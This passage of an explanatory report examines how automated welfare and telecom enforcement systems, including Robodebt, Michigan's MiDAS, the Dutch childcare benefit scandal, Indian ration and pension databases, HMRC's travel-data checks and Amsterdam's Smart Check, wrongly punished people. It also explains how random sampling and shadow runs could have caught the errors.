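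In 2015, after the massacre at a Peshawar school the previous December, Pakistan's government made every subscriber verify their SIMs by fingerprint within a few months, and operators blocked roughly a quarter of the country's lines. Deaths from terrorism fell sharply over the following years, but the army was also fighting a major offensive against militants near the Afghan border, and nobody has separated the two effects.

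Registration can still help police in individual cases, since a real name gives investigators somewhere to start and a careless criminal may use a SIM registered in his own name. More careful criminals pay for a line in someone else's name, so registration raises the price of an anonymous line. That may deter small-time fraudsters, but it is a minor expense for a gang that earns millions.

A better test would be possible in southern Thailand. The rule covered four districts of Songkhla but not the rest of the province, so researchers could compare bombings by type of trigger, before and after May 2020, inside and outside the boundary. If phone-triggered bombings declined inside the boundary and bombings with other triggers did not rise, the rule probably helped. Deep South Watch, a local organisation, already collects data on the conflict, and the police must have some record of the triggers,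 since their commander claimed a decline. The comparison would be imperfect, because most of the violence happens inside the boundary and the ceasefire affected the same places, but it would be much stronger evidence than the commander's statement.

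## How did automated welfare enforcement come to punish innocent people?

Governments that cut off phone lines have seldom checked how many belonged to genuine subscribers. Welfare agencies have made similar mistakes, stopping payments or demanding money back because of a computer match, but in several countries auditors, judges and official inquiries later reviewed the cases. Their findings are the best available measurements of how often automated enforcement punishes innocent people.

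### Robodebt and the averaged year

Australia pays benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the government's welfare service, every two weeks. The tax office held income figures for much longer periods, often a whole year. From about July 2015 to November 2019 the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of records in an automated process that became known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), described the steps:

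1. Software took the recipient's pay for the year from tax records.
2. It divided that pay equally among the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the earnings the recipient had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the average was higher, the department invited the recipient to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If the recipient did not show this, the department demanded repayment.

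Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses the job and draws benefits for the other 13, earning nothing. At rates close to those of 2016, a single unemployed adult received about A$528 a fortnight. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254 in a fortnight, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

| Period | Real earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight | Benefit due on real earnings | Benefit due on averaged earnings |
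|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | none claimed | none claimed |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$528 | A$5 |

The software would calculate an overpayment of about A$523 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, a total of A$6,800, although this person had reported honestly every fortnight and owed nothing. To disprove the debt, they would need payslips from the old job. The department went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so a letter sent in 2016 could concern casual work from five or six years earlier.

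Deanna Amato, whose court case forced the government to concede in 2019, had worked full-time for the first half of the tax year, then stopped to study and claimed a student payment.

Her pattern was normal. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar, analysed departmental data for the royal commission on Robodebt and summarised his results on Austaxpolicy. Among benefit recipients who had any earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5% to 10% of parents had a stable income through the year. More than 80% of the people with variable incomes had periods when they earned at least A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average. So averaging gave the wrong fortnightly figure for nearly everyone it was applied to.

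Averaging could also err in the recipient's favour. Someone who hid A$200 of earnings in one fortnight and earned nothing in the next owed A$48, but the software would find no debt because the average, A$100, was below the A$104 at which deductions started. Averaging therefore missed some of the small under-reporting the scheme was supposed to catch, while producing large debts for people who had moved between work and benefits.

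Under Robodebt, the Australian government asserted at least A$1.763 billion of unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026). Some of these people did owe money. The court's categories of claimants include people whose debts officials later recalculated properly and found to be at least as large as the amount recovered. Nobody has published the share of recipients who owed nothing.

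#### How it lasted four years

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In the March 2015 cabinet proposal, officials did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way they assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved the proposal as part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

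Several safeguards then failed. Australia's administrative tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the department kept using it on everyone else. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior social services official had intentionally misled that investigation, and that a manager at the Department of Human Services had misled colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct but judged the admissible evidence too weak for a prosecution. It cleared the four other people it investigated of corrupt conduct. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process broke the law.

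The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Several of the commission's 57 recommendations address how officials kept the problem from view (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). For example, it recommended that cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that the departments have a system for identifying important tribunal decisions.

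The government cancelled the averaged debts and promised to repay what it had recovered. It settled a class action for about A$112 million in 2021. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In June 2026 the court replaced the 2021 agreement with one worth up to A$548.5 million more. Most claimants can either take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending on whether the government had recovered money from them, or ask for an individual assessment. Relatives can also claim if they developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a false debt helped to cause.

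About 125,000 people registered for a share of the A$475 million set aside as compensation, according to SBS. That comes to about A$3,500 each after the litigation funder takes its A$35 million. The number of registrations was less than a third of the number of people the government had wrongly pursued, even though Centrelink had contact details and sent notices by post, email and text.

A related error continued for a time after the publicity about Robodebt. When officials could not tell exactly when someone had earned money, they spread the pay across the days of two or more benefit fortnights, as the Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* explains. This was also unlawful. The sums were usually smaller than under Robodebt because the pay was spread over weeks instead of a year, and people whose pay crossed from one fortnight into the next could lose or gain.

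### Michigan and the unanswered questionnaire

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia's, because its software issued findings of fraud as well as debts. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) did this from October 2013 to August 2015, in many cases without any decision by an official.

MiDAS compared claimants' records with their employers' wage reports and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two disagreed. According to court papers from a later damages case, the questionnaire often went to an online account that the claimant had stopped opening after finding work and no longer claiming benefits. If no answer arrived in time, the software recorded fraud. The software could also cause the disagreement itself by spreading a quarter's wages evenly across its 13 weeks, the same error Robodebt made over 52 weeks.

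Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which an unread message does not show. Yet the state imposed a penalty of four times the disputed amount on top of repayment, so a claimant accused of taking US$3,000 would owe US$15,000. It collected the money by deducting it from wages and seizing tax refunds, Government Technology reported. It also brought criminal charges, which it dropped against 186 people in 2017.

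The state reviewed the fraud findings after a federal lawsuit and pressure from Congressman Sander Levin. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, and of the first 22,427 that officials rechecked, 20,965 (the often-quoted 93%) were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). In a wider review of more than 62,000 cases in which the claimant had not appealed, the state reversed about 44,000, or 70%, according to WKAR (2017).

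The two rates differ mainly because the wider review included cases that staff had some part in handling. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018 that the error rate was 85% in the 40,195 cases that the software decided alone and 44% in the 22,589 cases with some human involvement. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate but left it very high. The staff presumably worked from the same wage records and unanswered questionnaires, which would have limited what they could correct.

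Some of the 44,000 may have owed money, since reviewers were deciding whether claimants had committed fraud, and a person can be overpaid through an honest mistake by an employer or the agency. But the state had accused them of a crime, and that accusation was wrong in seven out of ten cases.

The people in the wider review had not appealed, so an agency that judged MiDAS by its appeals would have missed all 44,000 errors. Records obtained by reporters indicated that the agency should have known of problems with its data more than a year before it stopped the automatic findings, but the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had imported old records incorrectly. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) announced that only trained staff now decide such cases. The state refunded more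 than US$20.8 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefit

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare fees in advance, and the parents pay the rest. The system harmed parents by combining software that chose whom to investigate with a rule that turned small faults into enormous debts.

The software was a risk classification model, which the tax authority used to score applications by the likelihood that they were inaccurate, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. It learned from earlier cases. Applicants with high scores got a closer look from an official. The authorities treated dual nationality as a sign of risk, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). This may well have reinforced itself, since a program that learns from the cases officials pursued in the past will tend to point them toward the same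 groups again. (SyRI, another Dutch risk-scoring system, which a court stopped in 2020, was separate.)

The harm came from the investigation that followed a high score, not from the score itself. Officials assumed that families were cheating if they made small paperwork errors or sent documents late, DutchNews (2023) reported, and under the "all-or-nothing" approach a family that failed to meet one requirement lost the whole benefit.

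Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000 in a year, with the state paying €10,000 and the parents responsible for the other €2,000. If the parents could prove only €1,800 in payments, the authority could reclaim the entire €10,000. A reduction in proportion to the missing €200 would have been about €167. The rule made this family's debt 60 times larger, regardless of how accurately the software had selected them.

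The Council of State, the highest administrative court in the Netherlands, upheld the approach for years despite knowing of its "disastrous consequences", according to *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (NL Times, 2024), which covers a parliamentary inquiry. The court changed course only in October 2019. By then, families had lost homes and marriages, and authorities had taken some children from their parents. The scandal became public in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

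The number of victims is still disputed. The government first expected several thousand, but 44,000 people received compensation. NL Times' *20,000 parents wrongly compensated* (2026) reports that, according to a newspaper's anonymous sources, at least 20,000 of them were not victims, and senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings. Each recipient got at least €30,000, so the mistaken payments would come to €600 million or more. People inside the administration have some interest in a lower count. The state had accused thousands of parents without good evidence, and if the sources are right, it then lacked the evidence to establish which accusations had been wrong.

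### Telangana's car owners and Haryana's dead

Two Indian states have each linked their government records to decide who qualifies for welfare. In Telangana, software called Samagra Vedika combines data from government databases into a profile of each resident. Officials use it to find households that look too well off for subsidised food, for example because a member owns a car or property.

The databases belong to different departments, which spell names and addresses differently, so the software has to match records approximately. The widow Bismillah Bee lost her family's rations because of such a match. According to press accounts, the software confused her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Both men's records may have been accurate before the software joined them. Bee peels garlic for a local business and has waited more than seven years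 for her rations, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. Officials eventually accepted the error but then refused her for a different reason.

Telangana cancelled 1.9 million ration cards without giving the holders a hearing, according to the Supreme Court of India (2022), which ordered officials to check every cancellation in the field. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* put the number at 2.1 million and reported that a computer program had applied 17 criteria.

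The checks found that the state had wrongly denied food to more than 15,000 people. According to press accounts of the state's results, this was about 7.5% of the roughly 206,000 applications that officials had rechecked by July 2022. If the same rate held for all 1.9 million cards, the state would have wrongly cancelled about 140,000. The true number could be lower, since families with a good case were probably more likely to apply. It could also be higher, because officials were checking up to six years after the cancellations, and some households' circumstances would have improved by then. Bee's experience also suggests that an applicant could prove the original mistake and still be recorded as "ineligible".

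Telangana's government defends the system by citing the subsidy money it has saved. The argument has some merit, since ration lists contain duplicates, dead people and prosperous households, and if most of the cancellations were correct, the savings are large and free up food for others. But the total includes the rations that Bee didn't receive. A wrongful cancellation saves as much as a correct one, so we can't tell from the total whether the system works. In January 2024 the state was using the same software to assess applications for new ration cards, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

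Haryana, where the telecom department piloted ASTR, ties pensions and other benefits to a family database called Parivar Pehchan Patra. The database listed some living people as dead, and their pensions stopped. In September 2022 Dhuli Chand, who was 102, rode through the town of Rohtak in a mock wedding procession to show officials that he was alive. His pension resumed soon afterwards.

Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that the state had stopped about 63,000 old-age pensions using data from the family database, and that officials later found that about 44,000 of these pensioners (70%) were eligible. The count seems to include pensions stopped for any reason, so it doesn't show how many of the 44,000 the database had listed as dead. The error rate is far higher than Telangana's, but the two are hard to compare because Telangana's covers only people who came forward.

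Even simple software can produce a mistake like the one in Dhuli Chand's case. Either somebody entered a death wrongly or a program attached one man's death to another man's record, and the payment system stopped his pension. Pensioners in his position have particular difficulty objecting, because officials tend to trust their records more than the person at the counter. Haryana eventually found many of the errors by visiting people, which it could have done before stopping their payments.

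### Britain's missing travellers

The British case is the most recent and the best documented, because the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) includes the results of both the pilot and the rollout. HMRC, the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, and parents generally have to live in the UK to receive it. After the first claim, HMRC may have no contact with a family until the child turns 16, so a family that emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving money for years. HMRC estimates that fraud and error of all kinds cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of what it spent on the benefit.

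The Home Office, which runs the borders, compared child benefit records with flight data and picked out parents who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. HMRC suspended their payments immediately and wrote to ask for proof that they lived in the UK.

The flight data came mostly from details that airlines send before departure, so someone who cancelled a holiday at the last minute could appear to have left. Families that flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel had no return flight to the UK on record, and neither did parents in Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and drove across the border. HMRC knew from the Home Office that the data could not establish where anyone lived, and in the 2024 pilot experienced staff first searched payroll tax (PAYE) records for signs that the parent was still working in the UK, and dropped the case if they found any.

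HMRC removed this check for the rollout that began in August 2025. A minister told parliament that it did so to streamline the process, according to HM Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2026). But the auditors reported that the experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and that it brought in temporary staff and judged the payroll records too complicated for them to interpret. Working-level staff decided to remove the check at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC had no senior official responsible for the project and did not formally assess the risk.

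HMRC also started sending an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area. The Home Office search now looked back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer window made HMRC more likely to ask a parent to account for an absence from before their child was born.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
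|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before HMRC stopped payment | 5,327 (22%), after HMRC stopped payment |
| Confirmed eligible in some other way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Judged ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The 5,327 families in the second column show most clearly the harm of dropping the check, because HMRC could have used its own records to clear them without stopping their payments. A family with two children receives about £45 a week.

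The missing check explains only some of the wrongly stopped payments. Of the 14,156 eligible families whose payments HMRC stopped, 8,829 (62%) did not show up in the payroll check and would probably have lost their payments anyway. The check cannot clear parents who are self-employed or living on benefits, and The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported that these parents make up most cases. Even in the pilot, which included the check, HMRC stopped payments to 3,656 families and found that 1,411 (39%) were eligible. HMRC still took the pilot as support for suspending payments before making enquiries.

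#### What "ineligible" included

In both the pilot and the rollout, HMRC ended payments to families who never replied, so the 38% of rollout cases that it judged ineligible includes an unknown number of people who only failed to reply. In January 2026 HMRC's chief told MPs that, in an interim count, 1,109 of the families, just under 5%, had been non-compliant, and another 5,600 had not responded and "were deemed to have left the country", as PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) put it. If HMRC later counted all 5,600 as ineligible, they make up about 62% of that group.

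The precision of the flight data therefore depends on how many of the families who did not reply had emigrated. If all of them had, about 38% of the flags were right. If HMRC counts only the cases it had established in some other way by January, the figure is 5%. The true figure is probably much nearer 38%. A family that has moved abroad will not answer a letter sent to its old address, while a family still in Britain has £45 a week to lose and will usually ring up. A missing reply is better evidence here than it was in Michigan, where most of the people who failed to answer no longer had a payment to lose. Still, some eligible parents will have failed to reply because they had moved house within Britain, were in hospital or gave up on a 70-question form.

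After the outcry, HMRC let parents confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, so some families who had left may have wrongly kept their payments. HMRC believes this change explains why the rollout found a smaller share of ineligible claims than the pilot.

HMRC discovered the problem through parents' phone calls, which rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,798 in the week of 20 October. MPs and journalists took up the cases in mid-October. Formal complaints about child benefit did not increase, so an official monitoring only complaints would have missed the problem. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, restored payments in bulk and apologised. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, about £63 each.

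HMRC still has a reasonable case for the project. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million gross, and it argued beforehand that the alternative was to ask every family to confirm its eligibility periodically, which would bother millions of people to find a few thousand who were ineligible. But HMRC could have targeted travellers without stopping their payments first. Since March 2026 it has given parents a month to reply before suspending payments.

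### A face check before the food

In India's newest case, the state checks women even if it doesn't suspect them of fraud. Since July 2025 pregnant women, new mothers and mothers of children under three have had to pass a face check to collect their monthly food package from the state. Workers at anganwadis, the village centres that hand out the food, run the check on their phones through a government app called Poshan Tracker. They first enrol each woman by verifying her Aadhaar number, usually with a one-time code sent to the phone number on her Aadhaar record, and taking her photo. At each collection they take a new photo, and the app compares the two.

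The app compares one face with one stored face, so it typically errs by failing to recognise the right woman, and she goes home without food. A cheap phone, poor light or a weak signal can cause this. Telangana's pension checks sometimes failed in the same way.

The one-time code is a further obstacle because it goes to the phone number on the woman's Aadhaar record. If that number belongs to a husband working in another state, the worker has to reach him while enrolling his wife. If an operator has disconnected the number, no code arrives, and the woman must update her Aadhaar record before she can enrol for food.

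The face check is meant to stop food from being sold or claimed for women who don't exist, and some food does go missing. But it mainly catches someone collecting in another woman's place, who may be a thief or a relative such as her mother-in-law. It does nothing about food that disappears before it reaches the village. For anyone to judge the trade-off, the government would need to publish how many women the workers turn away and how many of them later pass the check. The enrolment figures that officials like to quote include neither.

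### Four kinds of failure

These systems went wrong in four ways, and nearly all of them in more than one.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Clearest example | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful rule | The law does not allow the rule, however good the data | Averaging in Robodebt | Wage-spreading in Michigan; all-or-nothing repayment, which Dutch courts abandoned in 2019 |
| Bad data | A record is false or incomplete | Living pensioners recorded as dead in Haryana | Flights that HMRC's families never took; Michigan's old computer records |
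| Wrong match | Accurate records of two people become one person's | The rickshaw puller and the car owner in Telangana | Misattributed travel records in Britain |
| Silence read as guilt | Officials treat a missing answer as proof | Michigan's questionnaire | Robodebt's demands for old payslips; late paperwork in the Netherlands; families who did not write back to HMRC |

These failures need different remedies. The tax office's figures in Robodebt were largely accurate, so better data would not have prevented the false debts. Telangana could have corrected every spelling in its car register and still confused two men with similar names.

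The Dutch rule is the hardest to classify because the highest court accepted it for years. Officials could say they were following the law, and the rule would probably have passed a review of legality before 2019. Its fault was that the punishment bore no relation to the mistake. Michigan's penalty of four times the debt had the same fault, and would have been harsh even for many claimants who really had been overpaid.

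A false rule, record or match produces a wrong accusation, which the accused person might still correct. Treating silence as proof turns the accusation into a decision, most often against people who have moved, fallen ill or stopped reading the agency's letters. Michigan is an extreme example. Even if its wage comparisons had been right most of the time, the software could not have established that a claimant meant to cheat, and an unopened message was not evidence of intent either.

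ASTR is vulnerable to wrong matches, bad data and treating a failure to respond as guilt. An unlawful rule is the least likely of the four problems because the nine-line cap and the re-verification procedure have a legal basis, but courts have not yet examined how the department applies them to a face match.

Officials were slow to notice these failures partly because the errors made their results look better until someone reviewed the cases. Robodebt's false debts counted as budget savings, and Michigan counted its false findings as detected fraud. Some of the 61% success rate in HMRC's pilot came from people who had not replied. India's telecom ministry likewise reports lines that their holders failed to re-verify as fraud it has stopped.

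## Which checks would have found the errors before the cutoffs?

Checking a handful of cases would have revealed many of the errors in automated welfare enforcement. HMRC found that 59% of the families whose child benefit it stopped in 2025 were eligible. If its staff had fully investigated ten random families from this group before stopping any payments, they would have expected to find about six eligible. The chance of finding none was about one in 8,000.

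An agency can make such a check in a shadow run, where it runs the system on real data and reviews the flags without acting on them. But each kind of failure needs its own check.

| Failure | Check | Access the checkers need | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful rule | Legal review of the rule as programmed | The program's rules and the statute, but no personal data | False records, and lawful rules with excessive penalties |
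| Bad data | Tracing a random sample of records back to their source | Original forms, other agencies' records and the people themselves | Rules that misuse accurate records |
| Wrong match | Testing on people known to be different | The live software at its live settings | How common such people are in the population |
| Silence read as guilt | A trial of the notice | Message logs, and staff to find people who did not reply | Whether the flag was right |

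### How to carry out each check

A legal reviewer has to examine what the program does, because a policy summary can leave out the step that breaks the law, as the Robodebt cabinet proposal did. Working through a few invented cases by hand helps. A case in which a claimant earned a whole year's pay in six months would have exposed the error in Robodebt's averaging. The review takes little effort, but it protects nobody if officials can ignore its findings, as they did before Robodebt.

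Tracing records to their source takes more work. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions does it every year to estimate fraud and error. For the 2024–25 financial year, it picked about 12,900 benefit claims at random. It studied its own records and then asked the claimants for evidence such as tenancy agreements and bank details, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*. For ASTR, staff could take a flagged line, get the original application from the operator and visit the person who uses the phone. They would find photos filed under the wrong customer and forms that a dishonest seller had filled in.

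Some problems are visible even earlier, in the list of data fields a program uses. Rotterdam scored welfare recipients with a program that was biased against migrant mothers in poor areas. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that the city could have identified the bias before using the program by examining its categories in light of Dutch welfare history. Similarly, someone who read that ASTR compares guardians' names could have asked what happens to women who marry.

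To check for wrong matches, C-DOT could recruit a few hundred pairs of twins, siblings and unrelated lookalikes, with their consent, and put their photos and real details through the whole system. Face software will probably confuse many of the identical twins, so the test would be most useful for checking whether the later steps clear them or put them on the list for operators. Telangana could have tested name matching the same way, by giving its software pairs of different men with similar names and counting how often it merged them. Such tests show how the software handles hard cases, but estimating the total number of false matches also requires knowing how common those cases are.

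The department could run a notice trial without access to the algorithm. It would take 1,000 flagged lines, randomly assign each one a text, automated call, letter or home visit, and leave all the lines working. It would then compare how many people received, understood and acted on each type of notice. The most important step is to visit the people who did not respond and ask why.

HMRC skipped this step. Its pilot originally invited parents to telephone interviews, but few attended and HMRC dropped the interviews, the National Audit Office reported. The low attendance was a sign that HMRC's messages might not be working. The team did not consult HMRC's own customer-experience specialists about the letters for either the pilot or the rollout. HMRC argued in an internal document that suspending payments would prompt people to get in touch, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown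 under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

### What a sample of 300 lines can prove

Suppose the telecom department had picked 300 lines at random from the 8.8 million before operators cut them. Staff traced the users of all 300 and established that none was a genuine subscriber. If a share *w* of all the flagged lines was genuine, the chance of getting this result would be

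(1 − *w*)^300.

At *w* = 1%, the chance is 4.9%, and it shrinks as *w* grows. The department could therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the lines were wrongly flagged. Statisticians approximate this limit by dividing 3 by the size of a sample that contains no errors.

However, 1% of 8.8 million lines is 88,000, so even if the sample contained no errors, the system could still cut off roughly that many innocent people.

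| Random lines checked | Genuine lines found | 95% upper limit on the genuine share | Same share of 8.8 million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | about 836,000 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | about 88,000 |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | about 226,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | about 8,800 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | about 880 |

A small sample can therefore quickly expose a bad system, but it takes a large one to show that a system is good enough to use on millions of people. The size of the country makes almost no difference to the percentages, but the same percentage means many more people in a larger country.

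The calculation also depends on how the staff treat lines whose users they cannot find. If they trace 260 users and fail to find the other 40, they cannot assume those 40 are fraudsters. If all 40 were genuine, the error rate would be 13%, or more than a million lines.

A single sample can also miss errors in a small category. Suppose 90% of ASTR's flagged lines come from sellers who reused one photo hundreds of times, and 10% come from groups of two or three similar faces. A sample of 300 would contain only about 30 lines from the small groups, where lookalikes are most likely. Finding no errors among those 30 would still allow an error rate as high as 9.5% in that category. The department should draw 300 lines from each category. If it wants to compare women with men, or older with younger subscribers, it should also draw 300 from each of those groups.

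### Why missed deadlines and appeals cannot replace a sample

Genuine subscribers also miss re-verification deadlines, so the department cannot tell from missed deadlines how many flags were right. It could measure how often genuine subscribers miss them by sending the ordinary re-verification order to about 400 randomly chosen lines that ASTR had not flagged, and keeping them all connected whatever the outcome.

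Nearly all of these subscribers would be genuine, so their failure rate would be within about five percentage points of the rate for all genuine subscribers. The message would have to say that it was a random check, which might make people respond a little differently.

The department could use that number and the 95% cut rate to work out the precision of ASTR's flags, assuming that every fraudulent holder fails and that genuine flagged subscribers fail as often as everyone else. If 30% of the random group failed, for example, the precision would be about 93%.

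In HMRC's pilot, about 14% of the families judged ineligible later had the decision overturned on appeal, according to The Detail. That is roughly 310 of 2,245 families. If HMRC calculated the pilot's advertised success rate of 61% before these reversals, the corrected rate was about 53%. The 14% is a minimum estimate of the errors, because some families with a good case will not have appealed.

The overturn rate, which counts only the decisions people appeal, can be badly misleading. Imagine two systems that each cut 100,000 lines:

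- The first wrongly cuts 1,000 genuine subscribers. Of these, 300 appeal and win, while 100 fraudsters appeal and lose. The overturn rate is 75%.
- The second wrongly cuts 20,000 genuine subscribers, but it is so hard to appeal that only 200 do so and win. Another 200 fraudsters appeal and lose. The overturn rate is 50%.

The second system looks better on this measure although it harms 20 times as many people.

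### Why unflagged lines belong in the sample

Checking only flagged lines cannot show how much fraud a system misses. Even if staff checked 3,000 random unflagged lines and found no fraud, as many as 1.2 million of India's 1.2 billion lines could still be fraudulent. The amount missed affects whether the cutoffs are worthwhile, because a system that catches little of the fraud may just move it to lines it cannot detect.

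Unflagged cases also help test the staff who check the files. Staff who know that a computer has marked every file as suspicious may find what they expect. If a supervisor mixes in unflagged files without identifying them, the supervisor can also see the staff's error rate.

DWP does this with a program that looks for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to new claimants waiting for their first benefit payment. The program sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests along with the high-risk ones, without showing them the risk ratings, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). Fraud was 2.9 times as common among requests rated high-risk as in a random sample.

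That ratio doesn't measure how often the program is right. DWP estimates that fraud and error affected between £0 and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it advanced in 2024–25, or at most about 7.5%. If the same share held for the number of requests, the program would be right about 22% of the time at best, and the rest of the people it flagged would be genuine.

The staff's decisions are also an imperfect standard. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to parliament, DWP's most senior official acknowledged that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent, though it has one for benefits as a whole (Schofield, 2025).

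### Amsterdam's shadow run

Amsterdam carried out one of the most thorough tests of a welfare fraud detection program, then abandoned it. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to replace caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The program scored each application on 15 details, such as the applicant's assets and number of known addresses, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

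The shadow run covered applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The journalists gave these figures for the original program:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the program flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
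| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The program looks biased against foreigners on the first three measures and against Dutch citizens on the last. The measures disagree because the two groups have different base rates. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch citizens' applications and 60% of foreigners' applications counted as worth investigating. When base rates differ, a program that makes any mistakes cannot equalise all of these measures. The people who assigned the labels behind those base rates may have been biased too.

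The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of wrongful investigations. It reweighted the past cases the program learned from, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose files had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This removed most of the gap.

The bias returned in the opposite direction when the city tried the program on live applications in 2023. The program wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more applications than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the ones worth investigating. The city ended the project in November 2023, after the program had processed nearly 1,600 applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create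 Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Some of the new bias may have been due to chance. If the program wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap that large would appear about one time in six even if it treated them equally. The city could not tell how much of the bias was chance, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. A second shadow run on new applications, after the city changed the weights, might have answered this without exposing anyone to a wrongful investigation.

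#### Who approved it and who objected

Before the live pilot, the city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved the project. The city also told the public that the program treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. This claim still appears in *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register.

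The city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, disagreed. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop, arguing that the program was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had taken some of the council's earlier advice, such as leaving out age, but went ahead with the pilot.

Testing found the problem before the program came into regular use, and the city ended the project. It had cost about €535,000, far less than Australia paid for Robodebt. But the process was still unfair, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. The city promised a report on that bias and has postponed it several times.

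### DWP's models after the pilot

A pilot's results can also go out of date. To justify using a risk-scoring algorithm to check housing benefit claims, DWP cited a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases were receiving the wrong amount. After three years of live use, the figure was one in three, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The privacy group obtained the data from DWP and calculated that the unnecessary reviews had cost £4.4 million. The drop might have several causes, such as a change in the claims or an unusual pilot group. Checking a small random sample each year would have revealed the drop.

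DWP has published more about the advances program. Its 2025 assessment compared how often the program referred people in different groups to staff and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that staff rejected the request. People aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be referred as UK nationals, and their referrals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals.

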